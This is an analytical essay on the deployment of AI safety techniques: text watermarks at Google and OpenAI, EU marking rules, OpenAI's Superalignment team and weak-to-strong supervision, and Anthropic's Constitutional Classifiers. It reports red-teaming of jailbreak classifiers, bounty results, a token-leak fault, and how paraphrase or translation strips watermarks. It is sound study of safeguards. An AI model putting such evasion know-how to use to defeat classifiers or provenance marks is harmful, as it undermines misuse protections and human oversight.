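In October 2024, Dathathri, See and colleagues published Google's method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* as *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. They say that strict demands on text quality, detection and computational efficiency had kept watermarks out of production systems. SynthID-Text changes only the step that picks the next token, so engineers can add it to an already trained model. They also made it work with speculative sampling, a common way to speed up generation, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them.

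SynthID-Text has two modes. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, one gives a stronger watermark but slightly reduces quality, and the other leaves quality intact. Google tested the second mode with Gemini users. It compared their feedback on nearly 20 million responses, some watermarked and some not, and found no sign that the watermark made the answers worse.

The experiment was unusually large, and it tested whether real users would notice a difference, which laboratory tests cannot settle. Gemini users could not see the watermark, so their ratings reflect the quality of the answers. OpenAI was worried about a different reaction, that of users who had imagined that somebody could catch them. OpenAI had reached the same conclusion about quality in its own documents, and it later reported that watermarking had no effect on how often ChatGPT users gave a thumbs-down. Neither company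 had evidence of a loss in quality, so quality cannot explain why they decided differently.

Aaronson says that Google deployed the watermark in all its Gemini text models. He considers it very similar to his own proposal, though the tournament is a different mechanism. He regrets that Google heavily restricted access to the detector, which made the watermark of little use to teachers who wanted to check students' essays.

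### Why the same idea fared differently

Much of the difference probably arose because OpenAI had more to lose. It depended on ChatGPT for most of its revenue in 2023 and 2024, while Google earned most of its money from advertising and Gemini was a newer product. This is an inference, as neither company has published an estimate of how many users a watermark would drive away. The argument is also weakened by Google's effort to catch up with ChatGPT, which gave it its own reasons not to annoy the users it was winning.

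Google's restriction of its detector may matter more. A watermark exposes a user only if a teacher, an employer or an editor can test for it. Google could mark every Gemini answer and still give students nothing to fear, whereas people at OpenAI were discussing a tool that outsiders might use to catch cheating. Google's decision was therefore easier than OpenAI's. It also brought less benefit, since the public learns little about where a text came from if few people can check for the mark.

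The difference between the two cases lay in the inventors' positions, since both companies owned the product and controlled the model, the interface and the detection key. The SynthID-Text paper has 24 authors, who work at Google DeepMind and Google. Google already sold SynthID as its brand of watermark for images, so text extended an existing product line. Aaronson was an academic visitor at OpenAI, and his scheme had no existing product to join.

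Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Pushmeet Kohli, one of its senior research executives, also signed Google's paper. Executives sometimes sign papers to which they contributed little, and no account shows Hassabis pressing for the launch, but his name suggests that top leadership approved the project. At OpenAI, the people with the authority to launch disagreed, which made it easiest to leave the product as it was.

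### How European law changed the decision

Other governments had tried to influence OpenAI before the European Union did. According to CJR, OpenAI and Google were among the companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in the summer of 2023 to develop ways of telling users when content is AI-generated, such as watermarking. OpenAI developed a text watermarking system but did not release it. Aaronson had hoped that California would require every company to watermark, which would have removed the disadvantage of going first, but the state's law covered images, audio and video and exempted text.

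The European Union's AI Act does cover text. Article 50 requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending package called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026). Companies that fail to comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

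In June the European Commission also published a voluntary Code of Practice with practical measures for meeting the duty. OpenAI announced its support a day later in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). A company that does not sign must still show by other means that it complies with the duty.

Anthropic moved before OpenAI. In early August it announced a watermark based on SynthID for text from its Claude models and applied it worldwide to new models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*. Some customers objected. The technology blogger John Gruber attacked the watermark as a corruption of the prose, and Aaronson replied that Gruber had misunderstood how a model picks its words. But the condition in the 2023 survey no longer fully held, because Google and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's main rivals, now had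 watermarks too.

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. It was already using Google's SynthID for images and audio, but it built a new system for text. OpenAI says on its help page that it did this because a scheme that depends too heavily on its key can give nearly the same answer each time a user repeats a question, and because textGrain gives the company finer control over the balance between variety and detection. At each step, textGrain prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities, which average out to the original ones. The key selects a version, and the model then makes a fresh random choice from it.

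The new watermark is still easy to weaken. The table shows OpenAI's results from two separate tests on English text, as reported in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026). The detector was set to flag about 1% of unmarked passages by mistake.

| Passage | Share of watermarks detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | about 80% |
| 400 tokens, unedited | about 95% |
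| 400 tokens, unedited (editing test) | about 92% |
| 400 tokens, 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| 400 tokens, 25% of words replaced by synonyms | 17% |

Detection was much worse on mathematics. It also varied by language, from 69% in Spanish to 42% in Romanian before OpenAI strengthened the signal in the weaker languages. These rates cannot be compared directly with the 99.9% in the older documents, because the method changed and nobody has published the conditions of the earlier test.

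OpenAI's objections from 2024 therefore still applied in 2026, because translation could still remove the watermark and the detector could still lead to false accusations. The law had changed, and OpenAI gives that change as its reason for the launch. ChatGPT's text carries the watermark by default only in the EU, which supports this explanation. Elsewhere, the watermark is off by default for developers who use OpenAI's models through its API, but they can turn it on. Anthropic's worldwide rollout shows that OpenAI could have gone further.

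Law can thus force a company to adopt a technique when persuasion and voluntary promises did not, partly by putting competitors under the same duty. It has less control over how well the company implements the technique. The AI Act sets no numerical standard for detection, and Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules* that it is uncertain whether textGrain complies. The Code of Practice does not require watermarks in code snippets or in outputs shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 English words.

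Gemini had its watermark two years before the European deadline, so the law required Google to do something it already did. OpenAI's adoption is recent and partial. Its help page, updated in late November 2026, describes the EU watermark as part of the product but doesn't give the share of text that carries it. Like Google, OpenAI has restricted access to its text detector. Researchers and academic institutions can apply, and OpenAI decides case by case, so a teacher still can't use the detector to check a suspicious essay.

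## Internal champions and OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's text watermark had an inventor but no evident sponsor with power over ChatGPT, and the company held it back for years. Google DeepMind put probes into Gemini without anyone visibly having to fight for them. These two cases leave it unclear how much a safety technique depends on a champion. Studies of hospitals and technology companies offer some evidence, as does OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had a cofounder as its champion and lasted less than a year.

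### What a champion does

In a 1963 *Harvard Business Review* article on radical inventions, Donald Schon wrote that a new idea either finds a champion or dies. According to Legal Evolution, Rogers holds that having a champion does not guarantee success, but that an innovation that breaks sharply with existing practice will probably fail without one. Rogers also thinks that a champion needs skill with people more than power.

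Other researchers disagree about how much power a champion needs. Reibenspiess, Drechsler and colleagues, in *Enabling Innovation Champions in Organizations*, reviewed 85 articles, mostly on private companies, and found no agreed definition. Some writers exclude managers, while others expect to find champions near the top of the hierarchy. The articles credit champions with 56 traits, 26 skills and 11 kinds of knowledge, too many to distinguish them from almost any other ambitious employee. The review also quotes a definition that is more useful for AI labs, in which a champion promotes an innovation by acquiring resources "without regard to the resources currently controlled". This fits a safety researcher who needs thousands of chips that someone else allocates.

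A champion's power probably does help. In the study of 25 hospitals, the features of the technology mattered much more than organizational factors, but having the chief executive as champion was among the most influential of those factors.

Schon's maxim is hard to test as it stands because observers can nearly always find someone who supported a surviving idea and call that person the champion. There may be no record of who argued for an idea that died.

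### Evidence from health care

Health care has the most quantitative evidence on champions. *The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care* (Santos, Graham and colleagues, 2022) screened 7,566 records and kept 35 quantitative studies. The table shows how the results split in the four categories with enough studies to support a conclusion.

| What the studies measured | Studies | Better with champions | Mixed | No effect | Worse with champions |
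|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption by a whole hospital, clinic or system | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Use by individual doctors, nurses and other staff | 17 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Staff knowledge and attitudes | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Patients' health or experience | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Santos and colleagues called champions effective in a category if at least 60% of its studies found a significant benefit. Only adoption by whole organizations met that threshold. That category is also the closest to a frontier lab, where a few executives decide for everyone. But the result rests on only seven studies, and the threshold doesn't account for how large each effect was.

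The measurement was weak as well. In 25 of the 35 studies, researchers used a single yes/no or rating question to establish whether there was a champion. Nobody checked whether staff had enough contact with the champion for it to matter. Most studies also surveyed people at only one point in time, so they cannot distinguish the effect of a champion from the effect of good management at a hospital that would have adopted the innovation anyway. Santos and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot show that champions cause adoption.

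A few studies had better designs. In one Canadian hospital, researchers randomly assigned champions for flu vaccination to 23 units and compared those units with 23 similar ones. Vaccination among staff was 11% higher in the units with champions, where it rose from 44% to 54% in a year.

A study of a neonatal intensive care unit in India compared care before and after the unit lost its two champions. They had trained nurses in skin-to-skin care, in which a mother holds her baby against her chest, and shown mothers educational videos. After a transition period, with no champions in the unit, the odds that a baby received skin-to-skin care fell by about half, and the average time fell by roughly an hour and a half a day. Breastfeeding, which the champions also promoted, did not change significantly. The study covered only one hospital, and other conditions may have changed over the same years.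 Still, the decline is what one would expect if skin-to-skin care had never become routine.

Later research has not filled the gaps. Lüchinger, Audétat and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing collaborative practices in healthcare settings using champions*, reviewed 41 articles and found that little is known about how institutions select and train champions or how effective those champions are. The evidence as a whole supports the claim that organizations with champions tend to adopt more, which is weaker than Schon's claim.

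### Ethics workers in technology companies

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studies people who try to change practice inside technology companies. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former employees on responsible-AI teams. They had contacted more than 150, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The interviewees worked on problems such as unfair treatment of demographic groups, not on catastrophic risk, but their position resembled that of a safety researcher who needs a product team to adopt a technique.

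Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs", because they had to build support person by person. The product teams were mostly friendly. One interviewee, "Sam", recalled no hostility, only teams that were too busy launching. Another, "Kate", avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. "Dave" asked who had influence on a team before he presented results to it.

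The main obstacles were product launches, performance metrics and reorganizations. Teams often consulted ethics workers after training a model, when a serious change would delay the launch. Companies rewarded staff for revenue or user numbers, and the benefits of ethics work were hard to express in those terms. "James", an intern, had to show that a product would lose more money without a safeguard than with it, but he never saw evidence concrete enough to do so. He also had three bosses in three months. Each reorganization cut ethics workers off from colleagues who trusted them and from knowledge of what others had already tried.

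Managers judged employees on launches and metrics, so pressing an ethical objection could damage a career. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, because he expected to be the one who found a problem near launch and would have no protection if he reported it. Interviewees said the burden fell hardest on colleagues from marginalized groups, who often felt most obliged to speak up.

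The interviewees wanted their leaders to provide staff and money, require reviews early in development, and let ethics workers insist on changes before a launch. Without this support, success depended on whether a particular product manager happened to care. Ali and colleagues call the result decoupling, a gap between what an organization announces and what its staff do or achieve.

### A public promise of computing power

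Superalignment began with far more support than these ethics workers had. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, announced a team that aimed to solve, within four years, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined, and that Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

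He was referring to OpenAI's promise to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Existing training methods rely on people to judge a model's answers, and people cannot reliably judge a system much smarter than they are. OpenAI therefore aimed to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and run it at very large scale to work on this problem, a plan that depended on the promised computing power. To check the researcher, the team would search automatically for bad behavior and suspicious internal patterns. It would also train some models to misbehave on purpose, to see whether its tests caught them.

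OpenAI worded the promise in two ways. The opening of *Introducing Superalignment* mentions the new team and then dedicates the computing power "to this effort". Further down, the announcement spreads the 20% "over the next four years" and assigns it to superintelligence alignment as a whole, to which OpenAI expects "many teams to contribute". The first wording sounds like a budget for one team, but the second allows OpenAI to count other teams' work and sets no schedule within the four years.

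The 20% was also a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount. If the company's compute later quadrupled, the whole promise would equal only 5% of the total.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

The team had no superhuman model to test supervision methods on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns et al. (2024) used an analogy in which a small model stood in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman system.

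They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task. It then labeled new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained the large model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to learn the best score it could reach. Their measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (best score − supervisor's score)

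In a made-up example, the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers 90%. The student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and that model, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. If it had only matched the supervisor's score, its PGR would be zero.

The students usually did better than their teachers. A large model has already learned a lot from its general training, so imperfect labels can be enough to show it which task to perform. But when the smallest supervisor taught the largest student on language tasks, the median PGR was only about 25%. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the paper's first version, reports that a change to the training objective raised this to nearly 80%. The new objective combines two penalties:

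loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own firm answer)

CE, or cross-entropy, measures how far the student's probabilities are from a target, and α sets the weight of the second penalty. If the supervisor labels a statement false but the student assigns a 90% probability to it being true, the first penalty pushes the student toward "false" and the second toward "true". The student can then keep a confident answer when the label is wrong. The researchers found that students trained this way copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.

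The method did not help when teacher and student were close in ability. OpenAI's summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), reported that a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, could bring GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's performance. That is much better than the supervisor but still a full model generation below what GPT-4 could do. Burns et al. warned that ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels falls far short of a strong model's full abilities, so current methods of training on human feedback may work poorly for superhuman models. The analogy between small models and human supervisors is also imperfect, because a strong model may imitate human mistakes more easily than a small model's.

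In Rogers's scheme, the technique had reached the matching stage at most, because OpenAI presented the work as a new research direction, not as part of how it trained products.

### Refused requests and two resignations

Sutskever was on the OpenAI board that fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. He voted for the dismissal, and the board chose him to tell Altman. After most of the staff rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. He did not formally leave the company until May 2024, but people familiar with the team said that he never came back to work and had no role in directing the team after November (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

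Leike resigned the same week Sutskever's departure became public. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members, and moved them to other work.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that vice president of research Bob McGrew delivered the refusals and that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

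One source said that nobody had defined the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team after ten months, but a company that planned to provide the computing power later had little reason to disband the group that would have used most of it.

The sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. They also had reason to stay quiet, since departing employees risked losing their equity under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticized the company. Altman said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

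Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly thanked Leike, agreed that safety work had to keep growing, and described an approach built on "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn read this as a shift from theoretical work on more powerful future models to testing models in development. If so, the company had changed its strategy, which is a legitimate reason to end a research program but does not explain why OpenAI under-resourced the program beforehand. Weak-to-strong training was experimental work on GPT-4, and OpenAI had praised it five months earlier.

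### What became of the method

According to a speaker biography published by OpenAI, Pavel Izmailov, one of the weak-to-strong researchers, moved from the Superalignment team to reasoning research at the company. Former members may have taken ideas from Superalignment into other projects without saying so, and outsiders could not see this.

Researchers elsewhere have continued to study the method since the team ended. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) tested the extra penalty on models from the GPT-2 family, using data about harmless answers, and found that it improved the student only slightly. This fits the original finding that the benefit is greatest when the student is far more capable than the teacher, since the GPT-2 models are much closer to each other in capability than GPT-2 is to GPT-4. Replacing the standard cross-entropy with a reversed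 version helped more consistently. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses the original three-step experiment and the PGR measure. Inside OpenAI, the method appears to have stalled, since the company neither announced that it had rejected the method nor reported using it to train a product.

### Authority, resources and a successor

A champion can fail for lack of authority, lack of resources, or lack of anyone to take over.

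Authority is the power to make other teams adopt the technique, or at least to take part in the decision. Scott Aaronson lacked it when he proposed a watermark for ChatGPT, and so did most of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed. Leike had a senior title and a team, but he could not allocate chips or overrule the people who did.

Resources matter most when a technique takes a lot of them to develop. Aaronson's watermark was finished and took little computing power to run, so more would not have helped him. Superalignment had researchers and public backing but needed chips that the company also wanted for its products. OpenAI publicly promised the team computing power, but the promise had no schedule, no agreed way to measure the 20%, and no outside party to check it. A fixed amount of computing power in each quarterly budget would have depended less on anyone's influence.

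A successor needs the champion's influence as well as the job. Leike, who already co-led Superalignment, stayed for six months after Sutskever stopped working, but Kahn's sources said that only Sutskever had enough political capital to win arguments over computing power. Sutskever's influence also depended on his relationship with Altman. The failed dismissal of Altman damaged that relationship, so the team may have been hurt by Sutskever's loss of influence as well as his absence.

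Five of the six sources said that the shortage of computing power grew worse after November 2023, which supports the view that the team depended on Sutskever. The sixth said that the shortage had existed from the start, which is compatible with the other accounts because a shortage can begin early and then worsen. All six agreed that the team never came close to the promised 20%, so even a cofounder's support did not secure those resources while he was still there. The case therefore supports Schon only in part, because although the team failed after it lost its champion, having one had not been enough to get it the computing power.

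### Reorganizations in 2026

OpenAI reorganized its safety work again two years later. In July 2026 its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the company put safety and research under one new vice president, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, and Chen (2026), *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The merger could correct a weakness that hurt Superalignment, because an executive who runs both groups can move staff and computing power to safety work without asking a rival for them. But the same executive is also responsible for research progress, and there may no longer be a senior person whose main job is to argue for safety when the two conflict.

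In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the report. OpenAI disputed it and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Even if OpenAI is right, the reorganization around the team may have ended some of the working relationships that Ali and colleagues found so important.

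The risk to individuals came up again in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In an open letter, they asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot check either side's account of the investigation. David Robinson, who had also worked on safety at OpenAI, left soon afterwards and criticized the company's culture in The Atlantic, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*.

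The dismissals will show whether a safety technique can survive the loss of advocates below senior leadership. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter about keeping models monitorable and still invests heavily in the research. Readable reasoning, one way to keep models monitorable, also has a senior executive's public backing, which Superalignment lacked in its last six months.

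## Constitutional Classifiers at Anthropic

Eight months after leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, Jan Leike co-wrote a paper on a safeguard that did reach a product. Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with Anthropic's Claude models and stop those that seek serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Between the paper and the product, Anthropic made the classifiers smaller, narrower and less strict, and set up new procedures around them. This case shows the redefining/restructuring stage in more detail than the earlier cases do.

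### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safety training on nearly every question in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reason in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an amateur trying to make a weapon would need detailed, reliable answers to a long series of questions. A defense could therefore let a few answers through and still remove most of the danger.

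They illustrate this with a project of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. With an unguarded model, the amateur completes each step 95% of the time. With the classifiers, they assume the amateur has a 60% chance of getting a full answer and a 40% chance of getting a partial one, which roughly halves the chance of success on that step. The average success rate per step falls to about 77%, and the chance of finishing all 50 steps falls from about 8% to roughly two in a million. The calculation exaggerates the benefit because real amateurs can retry a failed step, and Sharma and colleagues present it only as an illustration.

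The method starts with a constitution, a list in ordinary English of permitted and forbidden content. The example for chemical weapons permits explaining common medications and high-school chemistry, and forbids helping anyone acquire, purify or scale up production of restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers in every category. The researchers filter out accidental refusals, multiply the examples by translating and rewording them, and add ordinary harmless text. This produces a large labeled dataset that the team can regenerate for a new threat by editing the list. Classifiers trained without the permitted content refuse too much.

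Anthropic fine-tunes two language models on this data. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the output classifier reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it, so that the system can cut the answer off partway. Its training loss is:

loss = λ × (text-prediction loss) + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ), summed over the tokens *t* of the answer

Here *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, *p*ₜ is the classifier's estimate after *t* tokens, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy between the estimate and *y*. The text-prediction term, with weight λ, keeps the training stable. During training, the researchers gradually replace *p*ₜ with the highest estimate so far in the answer, because stopping an answer in the product cannot be undone.

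Neither classifier requires any change to Claude's own training, which Sharma and colleagues count as an advantage.

### A prototype too strict to use

Anthropic first tested a prototype by red-teaming, the practice of hiring people to try to break a system. Through HackerOne, a company that runs such programs, it invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten CBRN questions. About 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success turned out to be caused by an engineering fault that released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

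The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service, which was too much for a commercial product. The researchers then built a revised system on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the prototype's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and added more kinds of rewording to the training data. In automated tests, the revised system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

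These results are only partly comparable. The red-teamers attacked the prototype, not the revised system, and the 0.38-point figure, measured on 5,000 conversations, was for a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method had a false-refusal rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai. Much of the improvement over 44% came from better training and thresholds, but the figure was still more than four times as high with the broader constitution as with the narrower one.

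The defense did less well in a later public challenge, which tested another early version. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, and four of them got through all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. The classifiers made a universal jailbreak slow and difficult to find, but not impossible.

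### A policy that created the demand

Anthropic described its need in writing before it had a technique to meet it, whereas researchers at Google DeepMind had sparse autoencoders before they had a use for them. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels (Fortune, 2025). ASL-3 applies once a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic must then make its safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question".

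When Anthropic made this commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. The company had recorded what Rogers calls a performance gap before it knew how to close it. The gap would matter as soon as a model came near the threshold, and nobody knew when that would happen. Sharma and colleagues say they did their research as part of the policy's commitments and intended it for use with ASL-3 models.

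Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to launch under ASL-2, but had improved on tests related to biological weapons. The company decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next top model whether or not it had proved them necessary, because it wanted to be ready in time and expected to need practice. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on the tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out that the model required ASL-3, so in May 2025 it released Opus 4 with those protections as a precaution. It said it might remove them if further testing showed Opus 4 was below the threshold.

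Anthropic both wrote the policy its safeguards had to meet and interpreted it. In its safeguards report, it acknowledges several reasonable readings of "robust". It chose a mostly qualitative one, which required it to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in their way. It rejected stricter readings that would have required it to block every route, or to block the most likely ones without fail. It argues that the policy also calls for monitoring and rapid repair, which would be pointless if the defenses had to be perfect. This argument is fair, but the chosen reading also fits what the classifiers could do by 2025. The people who matched the technique to the problem could adjust both. The policy also became weaker in 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards are inadequate.

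### What Anthropic narrowed for Opus 4

The production classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the published research had focused on chemical weapons and on CBRN weapons in general. Anthropic said it was considering extending them to other CBRN threats. The classifiers were also smaller models than those in the public challenge, and the company set a lower target for false refusals. The constitution gained a third category, for uses that might be legitimate but are relevant to the threat.

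Anthropic also limited what it was trying to prevent. According to its announcement, the safeguards target long, detailed help with a weapons project, not single facts that anyone can look up, and do not aim to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions. This follows from the paper's reasoning about amateurs and long projects. It would be the wrong choice if a short exchange were enough to help someone, which Anthropic acknowledges is possible but considers less likely.

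Anthropic warned that smaller classifiers with a lower false-refusal target might be less robust than the ones people had spent thousands of hours attacking. In its automated tests, however, the release candidate blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from the earlier bounty program, while the system those red-teamers had faced blocked 93.1%. This test favors newer classifiers, though, because developers can learn from the old attacks and future attackers will try something else. Anthropic's case for Opus 4 therefore relied heavily on what its staff would do after a failure.

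### New work for the rest of the company

The paper had needed only researchers and a few engineers, but ASL-3 required work from people who had not helped devise the technique. Most of that work involved new procedures.

Some organizations, such as vaccine laboratories, may have good reasons to ask questions that the classifiers block. Anthropic therefore created a manual vetting process for exemptions, which checks whether an organization is legitimate, how it secures its data and whether it has followed the usage policy. Approved customers are exempt from some of the blocking, and the company keeps monitoring their use.

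Other people and systems had to find and repair the classifier's failures. Slower, more accurate classifiers review conversations afterwards, outside contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and a permanent bounty program pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. A language model generates variations on each reported attack, and engineers retrain the classifier on them. In a trial on past data, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but deploying it could take days. Each fix can also increase false alarms, which rose in the trial from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of expert-level biology questions.

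Infrastructure engineers had to make the classifiers behave consistently wherever Anthropic offers the model, including on other companies' cloud platforms. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive, must now consider whether the safeguards still hold before Anthropic launches a significantly different model, puts an existing one into a new product, or offers a new form of access, such as customer fine-tuning. If something undermines the argument for the safeguards, the officer has 30 days to investigate and correct the problem.

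The widest changes protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. A thief who copied them could run Claude without any classifiers, so ASL-3 pairs the classifiers with a security standard. Anthropic says it added more than 100 security controls. Any employee who needs the weights must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Developers must cryptographically sign their changes to the most sensitive code, and company devices block unapproved software. Anthropic also began to limit how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so it had to work out where its data was going. Under the standard, Anthropic expected 5 to 10% of employees to work on security, and it reported 5.2%.

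At launch, some people or systems were not yet following these rules, and Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. In Rogers's terms, the company was still clarifying the rules.

### The redesign of January 2026

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* post of February 2025 called the revised system's compute overhead moderate. A year later, the company treated that overhead as a reason to replace the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that the earlier system's overhead and refusal rate had limited how widely Anthropic could deploy the classifiers. Further red-teaming had also shown that two separate classifiers missed some attacks because the output classifier judged an answer without seeing the question.

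The researchers' first remedy was a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. It roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities, but it cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To save money, they put a cheaper model in front of it that screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, about 10%. This model can be overcautious because a false alarm sends the exchange for a closer look instead of causing a refusal.

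If the main classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the screening classifier costs about a third of that, and the arrangement costs about 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The screening classifier is then responsible for about three quarters of the total. In the final design, a nearly free probe on Claude's own activations takes over the screening. It passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the cost falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of what it was. For those exchanges the system combines both judgments:

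final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes. The table gives results from Cunningham and colleagues. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
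|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Screening classifier, then main classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute overhead is the best supported of these results. The robustness figures rest on so few discovered vulnerabilities that the last three designs are hard to tell apart, although all three look better than the first. Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak for the last design in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the program found some for the previous design, with considerable effort.

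Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05%, "an 87% drop from the original classifiers system". That drop is measured against the 0.38 points in the January 2025 paper. Compared with the old pair in the table, which refused only 0.073%, the drop is about a third. The design with two classifiers refused slightly less than the one Anthropic selected, but the company chose the latter because it needed much less computing power. The 0.05% also comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system typically scores real traffic without acting on it.

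According to Anthropic, the extra computing its classifiers require fell from 23.7% to about 1%, but the two figures are for different models. The 1% is for Opus 4, which is more expensive to run than the Sonnet model behind the earlier figure, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage.

### Who carried the work

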